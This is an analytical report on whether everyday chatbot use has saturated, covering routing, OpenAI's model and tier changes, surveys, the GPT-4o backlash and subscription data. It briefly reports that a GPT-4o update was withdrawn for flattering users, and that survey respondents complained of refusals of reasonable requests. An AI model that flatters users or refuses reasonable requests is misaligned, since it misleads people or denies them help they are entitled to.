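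The simulation favours the router by assuming that its mistakes always send requests to the large model, so quality never suffers. A real router also sends some hard requests to the small model. If 20% of requests need the large model and the router is right 80% of the time on easy and hard requests alike, it will send a fifth of the hard ones, or 4% of all requests, to a model that can't handle them. For someone who sends 26 messages a week, that is about one bad answer a week, often on the questions that mattered most. The router can avoid this by sending more doubtful requests to the large model, but then it saves less.

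Routing is hardest when a request looks easy but may not be. A short question about a headache may come from someone who slept badly or from someone who hit their head that morning. The router has to decide from what the person typed, which may not mention the injury. OpenAI added automatic routing to ChatGPT but later removed it for most users, which shows that routing is also difficult to turn into a product.

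### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of cheaper services can also build on open-weight models, so an improvement in the best closed models stays exclusive at most until open-weight models match it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capability. The gap in scores is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

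*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag may therefore be longer than four months for work that doesn't resemble a well-known test.

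For everyday use, even a ten-month lag is short. Anyone content with the best closed model of early 2026 could expect an open-weight model to match it by the end of the year. If their requests have stayed the same, they lose little by using the cheaper model, whether or not chat in general is saturated. A lag of a few months means only that people don't wait long for new abilities. It doesn't by itself show that chat is saturated, because open-weight models could trail by four months on abilities that matter to everyone.

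The lag between the best open and closed models also does not measure how far behind small models are. The strongest open-weight models usually need a data centre, and most people would use them through a company's website or app. Models that run on a phone are further behind, and Raffel's case for shrinking good-enough models depends on how far behind they are.

### Requests that depend on what came before

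The chat results in *Intelligence per Watt* come from single messages with one reply each, but real requests often depend on earlier messages or on text the user supplies. OpenAI's researchers had to show their classifier the preceding messages just to identify a message's topic. Most writing requests include the user's own text, and some people attach a lease or a set of test results.

WildChat also differs from ordinary ChatGPT use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that programming is four to seven times as common in it as in their broader sample, because the free research site attracted technically minded people. For their test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed messages that were unintelligible, very long or not in English. Almost half of the remaining chat requests fell under arts, entertainment and media. Only about 2% fell under healthcare, whereas a tenth of conversations in Rutgers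 University's panel are mainly about health.

Giving health and law more weight would barely change the score, because at least one local model passed on 98.1% of the healthcare requests and 98.6% of the legal ones, almost exactly the average for all chat. The more serious problem is that GPT-4o might miss a subtle medical or legal mistake in a reply when Qwen3-235B had made the same one. Having a doctor or lawyer mark a few hundred of these answers would tell us more about this than another half a million automatic comparisons.

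Follow-up questions also give a small model more chances to fall short. If it matches a large model on 89% of messages and its lapses fall at random, it would match the large model on every message of a five-message conversation only 56% of the time. In real use, lapses probably cluster in difficult conversations, so most short chats would go better than this and a few would go much worse. People can also correct the model if they notice a mistake.

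Saad-Falcon and colleagues extended their study to tasks with several turns and report that the general patterns hold. They used GAIA and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on tasks such as finding information with tools or working in a computer's command line. Neither resembles the kind of use where someone returns to the same chat for a week about a parent's care home, adding facts as they learn them.

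Conversations like that also require the model to ask for missing information, which single replies hardly test. A tenant who asks how to get a deposit back may not mention when they moved out or whether anyone inspected the flat. Good advice depends on both, so the best first reply may be a question. A judge that compares two replies side by side could easily prefer the model that guesses and writes a complete letter, even if it cites the wrong deadline.

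## How much of the available capability people use

Even when a stronger model is available, few people select it. In the summer of 2025, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and about 7% of Plus subscribers were using reasoning models. OpenAI then began choosing the model for users, but four months later it stopped doing so for everyone on the cheapest plans. This is the closest thing to a public test of whether ordinary users want a stronger model when it is chosen for them.

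### Four months with a router

GPT-5 came with a router that sent each request to either a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI wanted it to replace a crowded menu of models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

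When GPT-5 launched, free users had little chance to choose a reasoning model themselves. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* reports that a free account could select the reasoning model for only one message a day, while Plus subscribers could select it for 200 messages a week. Free accounts could send ten GPT-5 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched to the smaller GPT-5 mini. Plus subscribers could already choose reasoning models from a menu before the launch, but 93% of them had not been using them. Many people, then, use stronger models only when the product selects one for them. The figures don't show whether those people got better answers or wanted them.

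Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December OpenAI removed automatic model switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. ChatGPT then answered them with GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model. WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) describes Instant as the fastest version of GPT-5.2 and the cheapest to serve. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

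An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and OpenAI was paying to run them for users who brought in little or no money. OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

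Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each reason mattered. Someone who gives up after ninety seconds lowers the daily count and also prefers the standard experience, so this behaviour fits both the source's account and OpenAI's. The cost gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the router even if daily use had held steady. OpenAI also withdrew it from whole tiers without publishing figures for a similar group that kept it.

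The router also worked badly at first, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had to fix it within days of the launch. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that sells AI software, told the magazine, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Some users may have come to dislike reasoning models because the router used them at the wrong times.

Preferring the quick answer can be sensible. In the earlier illustrative table, moving from the model at c = 3 to the one at c = 6 adds less than 0.05 to the expected value of an easy request but more than 22 to that of a hard one. Suppose a two-minute wait lowers the value of an answer by 0.2 on the same scale. The wait would then be well worth it for advice on a deposit but not for a recipe. A router that sends too many recipe requests to the reasoning model will annoy people who would have been glad to use that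 model once a month.

OpenAI could separate the reasons by randomly assigning people to three groups. One would get instant replies from the fast model, one would get the reasoning model's replies with their normal delay, and one would get the fast model's replies after an equally long artificial delay. Comparing the two delayed groups would show how much people value better answers, and comparing the two fast-model groups would show how much the delay puts them off. Daily use would still be a poor measure of benefit, since someone who gets the right answer the first time has less reason to come back.

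On 14 September 2026 OpenAI also removed the router from its main paid plans, Plus and Pro, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT no longer switches to reasoning automatically on these plans, although it can still switch models for safety reasons. Subscribers now set the amount of reasoning themselves with a slider. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* expresses doubt that this will help, since people had largely ignored the old model menu.

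### What a free user gets

ChatGPT's free tier has changed several times since GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model in March, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it in May. In August, OpenAI moved free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The table compares three periods.

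| Free tier | August 2025 | March to June 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 Instant, then GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-6 Luna rolling out |
| Text messages | Ten every five hours, then GPT-5 mini | A variable limit in each five-hour window | Unlimited, apart from safeguards against abuse |
| Reasoning | Automatic, plus one message a day by choice | By choice, on GPT-5.4 mini from March | By choice, on Luna |

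The spring limits mattered most to people with long problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June, the free version of Instant could take in 16,000 tokens at once, or roughly 12,000 English words, including the conversation so far. The limit was 32,000 tokens on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. A tenant who pasted in a lengthy lease and several letters from the landlord could run out of room and might conclude that the model was forgetful. Even Plus and Go subscribers could send only 160 messages every three hours before a mini model took over.

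Since August, free users have been able to continue a text conversation without being moved to a weaker model partway through. Limits remain on file uploads, images, voice and data analysis. Free users also can't use Sol, the stronger model on some paid plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the Think button gives Luna more time instead of passing the question to Sol. Subscribers to Go, a paid plan, get the same models as free users.

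The Decoder reported in a headline that OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model. OpenAI objected that the model, Luna, was better than the free default it replaced. The Decoder accepted this but kept its main point that free users no longer had any access to the company's frontier reasoning models, and that many don't know it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Both are right, since free users got better answers in August but the strongest reasoning models remained unavailable to them, as before.

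The improvement was large on questions where mistakes can be harmful. OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, but if GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors in 20 of every 100 answers, Luna would have made errors in about 8 and Sol in about 6.

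A better model removed more than half of the faulty answers to questions that ordinary people ask, which is some of the strongest evidence that free chat was not saturated in the spring of 2026. The result also suggests that free users now lose little on this measure by not having Sol. Few users would have noticed either the improvement or the small remaining gap. At the assumed rates, someone who asks one such question a month would go from about two or three faulty answers a year to one, and might not spot any of them.

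Voice was the weakest part of the product for much of this period. In April 2026 Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which made it a model of GPT-4o's generation. He wrote that the assistant people could talk to wasn't the smartest one, though they naturally expect it to be. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* had noted the mismatch between voice and text when text chat was running on GPT-5.1. Karpathy used clips of voice mode fumbling simple questions to explain why people disagree about AI. The clips were accurate, but the model in them was about two years old.

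That example is now out of date. In July OpenAI replaced the old model with GPT-Live, which can pass harder questions to a stronger model and keep talking while it waits. Willison, who had mostly stopped using voice because the old model was limited, talked with the new one for an hour while walking his dog. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* reports that more than 150 million people a week use features such as Voice and Dictation, so the old model may have shaped many people's opinions of AI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, free users still get only limited time with a mini model called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, while Plus subscribers get three hours a day with the full model.

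### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

In January 2026, a month after withdrawing the router from most users, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Another OpenAI post from that month, *AI for self empowerment* (2026), defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value people actually get. The difference matters because people could use a small part of a model's ability and still get nearly all the value it has for them.

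In the paper, OpenAI measured use by counting the tokens its models produced for each person while working towards an answer. It called the total "thinking capabilities". A power user, meaning a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile of use, consumed seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. If the two comparisons describe the same people, power users also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages, so part of the gap comes from sending more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus subscriber.

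OpenAI included only Plus subscribers because they all had the same automatic access to reasoning models and tools. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out most ChatGPT users, so the "typical user" in the headline figure is a typical Plus subscriber. The company acknowledged that subscribers may be heavier users than other people, particularly in poorer countries, where $20 a month is a larger share of income. It also thought the figures understated the overhang because they left out users of the more expensive Pro plan.

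A more basic problem is that a gap between users doesn't show whether they use all the capability that would help them. Suppose someone who mostly asks for recipes could benefit from 100 units of reasoning a month and a programmer from 700. If both use the full amount, OpenAI would report a sevenfold gap. It would report the same gap if both used only a tenth of that and left the rest unused.

Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than results, so a subscriber who asks simple questions with reasoning on its highest setting looks like a power user. OpenAI called its measure an imperfect proxy and said it would keep improving it.

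In the paper's comparisons between countries, people in Singapore, the leading country, sent more than three times as many coding messages as people in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries sent only 46% more. Use of voice, search and image generation was also fairly even across countries, while use of data analysis and agents varied two- to fourfold. The differences between countries are therefore mainly in technical work and advanced tools, although writing, a common everyday use, also has one of the larger gaps.

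OpenAI argued that people lose out by leaving capability unused, citing its survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose jobs suit the advanced features would both use them more and save more time with them, so the correlation doesn't show that others would benefit equally. Among active users at companies on the Enterprise plan, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis, so more than four in five had tried each at least once.

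OpenAI had reasons to present low use as a problem that could be fixed. The paper also announced an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for helping governments bring AI to their citizens. This may explain why the paper doesn't discuss whether the median subscriber already has as much reasoning as they need, though it doesn't make the sevenfold figure wrong.

### Three readings of shallow use

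In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo, set out the company's view that models could do much more than most people saw from them in daily life, and that the leading company would be the one that turned research into useful products. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* grouped her with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as arguing that users are the bottleneck. That is a little unfair to Simo, who wanted to close the gap by improving the product. She planned for ChatGPT to remember context, connect to the services people use and act without waiting for a prompt.

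Most of that doesn't require a more intelligent model, so Simo's plan for consumers fits Altman's claim that chat itself has little room to improve. Unlike a strict saturation view, though, they expect people to ask for more once the product makes it easy. OpenAI's October update is an example. 凤凰网's *GPT-6免费开放，重置额度+1* (2026) describes how the old ChatGPT answered a request to plan a Sunday roast with a menu, a shopping table and a timetable, while the new one adds a control for the number of guests that adjusts the quantities on the shopping list. This is more useful to a cook who isn't sure how many people are coming, and the improvement owes at least as much to the design as to the model's intelligence.

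In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Benedict Evans called ChatGPT's usage "a mile wide but an inch deep". OpenAI's figures showed that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans argued that people who open a tool a few times a week haven't found a need for it on an ordinary day, and that talk of a "capability gap" lets a company avoid saying that its product doesn't clearly meet such a need. A better model won't necessarily help someone who can't think of anything to ask. They may not know how to start from a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

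Evans's figure doesn't fully support his conclusion. A thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, so someone in the 80% who sent fewer could still be using ChatGPT nearly every day. Anyone who signed up in November would also fall below the threshold. Rare use can be valuable too. Most people see an accountant once a year, and that doesn't mean accountants have failed to find a market. Evans would reply that AI companies promised to change how people use computers, and a tool that people forget about on most days hasn't done that.

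His doubt about better models fits the router episode. If WIRED's source was right, free users came back less often after OpenAI gave them more capability. But they also had to wait longer, so we can't tell whether the capability itself put them off. OpenAI could now test this more cleanly because, according to its release notes, GPT-6 can begin answering while it continues to think, which removes much of the wait.

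On the saturation view, models already do a good job with the recipes, explanations and letters people ask for, so people lose nothing by leaving the extra reasoning unused. This explains why so few Plus subscribers chose reasoning models when they could, but not why Luna's predecessor was still making so many more factual errors on health, money and law, or why agents are spreading. OpenAI's head of Codex said in October that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had reached 40 million active users, up from over 35 million in September, though many of them are probably programmers.

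The three explanations can each be true of different people. Usage records alone won't show how many people each one fits, because the explanations differ on why people don't make certain requests, and the records leave those requests out. Researchers would have to study the problems people face outside the chat window. They could ask a few thousand free users to note, for six months, every problem that took up significant time or money, such as a disputed bill or a benefits form. Experts would then judge which of these the best available assistant could have handled.

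If the experts found few such problems, the saturation view would be right about these people. If they found many, the next step would be to give half the participants an assistant that runs on the same model but notices such problems and offers to deal with them. If Simo is right, these people would hand over many more of their problems and keep doing so after the novelty wore off. If they ignored the offers and went on ringing the council or asking a brother-in-law, Evans would have the better explanation. Giving some participants a stronger model in the ordinary chat window would also show whether capability alone makes a difference.

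The October update can't serve as this test because OpenAI changed the free tier's model and the form of its answers at the same time. If free users start bringing harder problems to ChatGPT this winter, we won't be able to tell which change was responsible.

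## What users say in surveys and complaints

OpenAI's researchers had to infer from people's next messages whether they were satisfied. In surveys, people can say directly whether they are satisfied, but they can still report only the failures they notice.

### How satisfied keen users are

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked people to rate every assistant they had used in the past six months. The three independent researchers recruited mainly through Reddit technology forums in late 2025 and received 388 responses. They added DeepSeek and Mistral to the checklist partway through, so the scores for individual assistants come from a second wave of 237 people. Nearly 80% of those who gave details about themselves used an assistant almost every day, and half were developers or students.

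The scale ran from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied), with 3 as neutral.

| Assistant | People rating it | Average score | Extremely satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 24% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 27% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 13% | 17% |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 12% | 12% |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 21% | 21% |
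| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 14% | 33% |

An average of 3.7 or 3.8 is mild approval. Only about a quarter of ChatGPT's users were extremely satisfied, and almost a fifth were dissatisfied, even though they were keen enough to discuss AI on forums.

The top three assistants were statistically indistinguishable, but so few people rated Claude and DeepSeek that a real difference of about a third of a point could easily have gone undetected. The comparison between free and paying ChatGPT users, who gave average scores of 3.72 and 3.87, has the same problem. Awan and colleagues conclude that paying does not meaningfully increase satisfaction. But with only 69 people in each group, the data fit anything from subscribers being slightly less satisfied to their being about half a point more satisfied, which is nearly twice the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini. Subscribers may also ask for harder things, so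 similar scores could hide better service.

The survey also asked people to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Of 170 replies, 38 mentioned invented facts and 26 mentioned content filtering, such as refusals of reasonable requests. The next most common complaints were forgetting earlier instructions (17), usage limits (15) and slowness (14).

Complaints in this sample were split. Invented facts, forgetting, ignored instructions, repetition and poor reasoning, which a more capable model might fix, came up 86 times. Filtering, limits, slowness, long-windedness and flattery came up 73 times. If everyday chat were close to saturated, most of the remaining complaints should concern price, tone or convenience. The counts are rough because the researchers didn't check whether a second person would sort the replies the same way. They also worded the question as if everyone had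 a frustration, so even contented users had a reason to name one.

Unreliability was also the most common concern in a much larger study. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* is based on interviews that a version of Claude conducted with 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in December 2025. According to a summary by the company SmarterX, 26.7% named unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. It also reports that 81% said AI had already made some progress towards what they wanted from it. People may be more polite about AI when an AI interviews them, which makes their complaints more informative than their praise.

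Awan and colleagues also asked people which feature they most wanted. Image and video generation was the most common answer, with 25 of 159 replies, followed by memory that lasts between conversations, with 19. Better factual accuracy received 14. These answers support Altman's view that an assistant can become more useful without becoming more intelligent.

### How people divide their tasks, and whom they trust

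More than 82% of the people in Awan and colleagues' survey had used at least two assistants, and over half had used three or more. The researchers describe assistants as interchangeable utilities, which is what one would expect if progress had levelled off for everyday use.

The results of a broader survey are more mixed. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, recruited 1,999 American adults in June through Prolific, a paid research panel. All had used an assistant in the past month. Zou, who works at Profound, weighted the answers so that the sample matched AI users in age and education. Matching it to all adults would have given too much weight to groups that rarely use AI, and would have lowered the share of people who mainly use ChatGPT from 58% to 52%. People who answer online surveys for money may still be more at ease with technology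 than others of the same age and education, which this weighting can't correct.

ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different assistants for different kinds of task. This was clearest in coding, where 39% relied mainly on ChatGPT and 33% on Claude. ChatGPT and Gemini did relatively better on requests for information.

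People therefore seek out a particular assistant when it is noticeably better at something they care about. For everyday questions, most stay with one of the two best-known products. They may have found the differences too small to matter, or never compared the products.

Zou also asked why people chose not to use AI for certain tasks. They avoided it for companionship mainly out of distrust, for personal advice because they worried about how companies would use their data, and for creative work because they preferred to do it themselves. For information, coding and work, the main reason was cost. A more capable model might win over some of the people who distrust AI, but it wouldn't change the minds of those who enjoy doing creative work themselves.

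Only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general. Trust in a particular company was much higher among people who had used its product. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and 78%. Zou concludes that people come to trust an assistant by using it, but acknowledges that the survey can't rule out that people start using the assistants they already trust.

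Many people still check chatbot answers. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports a survey in which 48% asked follow-up questions to check an answer, and 39% said they verified answers. Rutgers University found that users almost never brought an outside source into a political conversation with ChatGPT. Both findings can be true if people check answers in another browser tab, which chat records don't capture.

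More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on those conversations. When people chose between hypothetical plans, they cared most about keeping human reviewers out of their chats. A company could meet that demand without improving its model.

### What the wider public says

Neither survey covers people who don't use assistants, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) does. For that report, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 adults in February. About half (49%) said they used chatbots, up from a third in August 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. About a quarter used them daily.

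Most users reported some benefit, but usually a small one. While 61% said chatbots helped their productivity, only 21% said they helped a lot. For being well informed, the figures were 58% and 17%. Only 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 74% said chatbots made no difference to their happiness. The benefits could be small because people's requests were mostly minor and the answers were already good, or because the answers often fell short. Pew didn't ask which was the case.

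The public doesn't seem to think that AI has stalled. When asked about its pace, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said about right and 2% said too slowly. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society over the next 20 years. But these questions were about AI as a whole, and someone can be alarmed by reading about AI proving theorems and still find that their own assistant plans meals no better than it did last year.

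Among people who didn't use chatbots, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited distrust of the answers' accuracy. About two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Gottfried and colleagues didn't separate people who had never tried a chatbot from those who had tried one and stopped, so the figures combine people with and without first-hand experience of the product.

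Pew didn't ask whether chatbots had improved or were already good enough, and no other published poll from 2026 appears to have asked the public either question directly. A single poll would be hard to interpret anyway, because people don't remember well how good an assistant was a year ago and may have changed assistants or plans since. It would be better to ask the same people every few months which version they use, which requests it failed and what they have stopped asking it to do.

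### What users lost with GPT-4o

People often find it easier to say what they valued in a product after it is taken away. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used #Keep4o over nine days that month. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6% that did both.

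People in the practical group had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their working methods around them, and the switch to GPT-5 suddenly made that effort useless. Some called the new model less creative. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Those who had treated GPT-4o as a companion described grief. One user had named the assistant Rui and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Many also resented having no say in the change. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts.

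Some complaints were about ability rather than warmth. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a user who found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. The user may have been right, given the router's early faults. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the complaint that GPT-5 was cold and, as its title indicates, rejects it. If that conclusion is correct, users noticed a real difference in manner but wrongly described it as coldness.

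After requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But users who selected the restored model didn't always get it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice.

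In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed time to move tasks such as brainstorming to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a tone and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the assistant sounds. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model for subscribers, who made up only about one in eighteen users. In that case, nearly 2% of subscribers were still choosing it daily.

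The announcement set off a second revolt, partly because users found the newer model colder, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until March, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort them by theme. Of these, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons. Trust or an ongoing relationship was cited in 37% of them, the model's style or the quality of its responses in 31%, users' rights in 29%, the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%, and personalised help or a shared history of working together in only 11%.

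The posts are weak evidence of how common these feelings were, because Lai's came from just 381 accounts, Wu's accounts averaged ten posts each, and anyone happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. They are better evidence of what people value. A benchmark gives every model the same new questions, so it doesn't measure the effort of learning how a replacement behaves. For someone who has spent a year adjusting their prompts, a model that scores higher on every test can be worse for months.

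What people want from an assistant can differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said GPT-5 did less to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Users may rate an assistant that praises a reckless business plan above one that points out the plan's flaw. The protest therefore supports Altman's remark that more intelligence is not what consumers want most, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't benefit from it. OpenAI's response also suggests that chat still had room to improve, since the company found several ways to make it suit people better.

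### Why satisfaction is a poor gauge of saturation

Satisfaction can stay flat while an assistant improves, because people judge a product partly against what they expected of it, and expectations rise with experience. Flat satisfaction alongside rising benchmark scores therefore wouldn't prove that people had all the capability they could use. Suppose someone expects 80 good answers in 100 and gets 85, then two years later expects 92 and gets 97. Bad answers have fallen from 15 to 3, but the assistant has beaten expectations by five answers both times, so the person may give it the same score.

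Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it an average rating of 4.16, while those who had used another assistant first gave it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between the best and worst assistants in the survey. It may come from expectations, if the second group had something better to compare ChatGPT with, but they may also have been using it only as a backup.

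Surveys of users also miss people who gave up. If 60 of the 100 people who try an assistant would rate it 4.2 and the other 40 would rate it 2.5, the average is 3.52. If 30 of the unhappy people then stop using it, the average among those who remain rises to 3.96, although the assistant hasn't changed. This may partly explain why people who had used ChatGPT for longer tended to rate it more highly, and why daily users gave it 3.89 and less frequent users 3.28. As adoption spreads, new and more doubtful users can also lower the average while the product improves.

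Those who stay can rate an assistant only on what they have tried. If someone uses it for recipes and birthday messages, their score is accurate for those requests but doesn't show how well it handles others. Awan and colleagues also point out that if most people are fairly content, average scores on a five-point scale will cluster between 3.5 and 4 even when users have clear preferences.

### What a lack of complaint does show

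A lack of complaints is more informative when people can see a failure for themselves. If assistants regularly gave bad recipes or garbled thank-you notes, people who use them every day would say so. Only 8 of the 170 frustrations that Awan and colleagues collected were about poor reasoning, which companies have spent much of their effort improving. In Pew's survey, only 9% of users said chatbots hurt their productivity. It is reasonable to take most users' contentment at face value for short drafts, ideas and simple explanations, where a much stronger model would probably add little.

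That doesn't extend to every common request. In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users had asked for medical advice, and many of them couldn't have recognised a subtly wrong answer.

People also protest more readily about losing something than about never having had it. Nobody campaigned for ChatGPT to remember past conversations before they knew it could. People may not protest even a loss if it affects only accuracy.

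## What people pay, and when they switch

Payment records are a stronger test than surveys of whether people want more than the free version gives them, because a subscription usually costs $20 a month. The records also show when people cancel and which company they pay next.

### How many people pay

About 3% of American households paid for AI in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), an NPR report from June. That figure, up about 10% from a year earlier, comes from the Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's own customers. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives a figure of about 2% from another bank, PNC, up roughly 155% in a year. The levels are close, but the growth rates imply that the share rose from about 0.8% to 2% at PNC and from 2.7% to 3% at Bank of America. The two banks have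 different customers and may count different services, so the growth figures are much less trustworthy than the level.

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of records. It covers 114 billion credit and debit card transactions that 174 million American consumers made between January 2021 and April 2026. The data came from the payments company Fiserv. Each transaction's description identifies the company paid, so the researchers could follow the same anonymous person from one AI provider to another. According to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), the main analysis used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, because someone who makes fewer may be using another card. This left 82 million people. Two of the four researchers sit unpaid on a Fiserv advisory council. One of those two,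 who is also a paid consultant, states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid were on plans costing $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely as those earning less than $50,000. That income gap is small for a product that costs $240 a year. If the lowest earners pay no more often than average, then at most about 5% of the highest earners pay, so a tight budget can't be the main reason why most people don't pay.

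The card records leave out free users and company accounts, and they may miss people who subscribe through Apple's or Google's app store. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of American AI users, 25.5% of whom had access to a paid subscription. Since about 56% of adults used such tools, that works out at roughly 14% of adults, nearly five times the 3% in the card data. Employers and universities pay for some of these subscriptions, and people who answer online surveys are probably keener on AI than most. Even so, the 3% figure misses a good many people who use a paid version, because it counts only those whose own cards show a payment.

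### How long subscribers stay

Egan and colleagues found that between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying the same provider after a year. OpenAI kept the most. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that of every 100 people who started paying OpenAI, 77 were still paying after one month, 65 after three, 55 after six and 45 after twelve. Anthropic kept about 30 of every 100 for the full year, and Google kept the fewest. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70 in the same data.

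Most of OpenAI's subscriber losses come early. It lost 23% of new subscribers in the first month, but only about 3% of those remaining each month in the second half of the year. It looks as though some people try the paid version and leave, while others keep it. Assuming retention falls evenly between the published points, the average new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) also reports PNC's average subscription length of seven months, which is close to this estimate. PNC describes subscriptions as "getting stickier", which could be true even with high cancellation rates if they used to be higher.

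People who cancel early may have been disappointed by the paid version. Or they may have needed the stronger model for only a month or two, for one difficult task such as a dissertation or a run of job applications, as we'd expect if hard requests were valuable but rare. The card records look the same in both cases. They also count someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude as a loss to OpenAI, although that person is still paying for AI.

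*Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares these rates with a median of 91% for business software. But that figure measures revenue from companies, which can't drop a program as easily as a person can cancel a chatbot, because their staff and records are tied to it.

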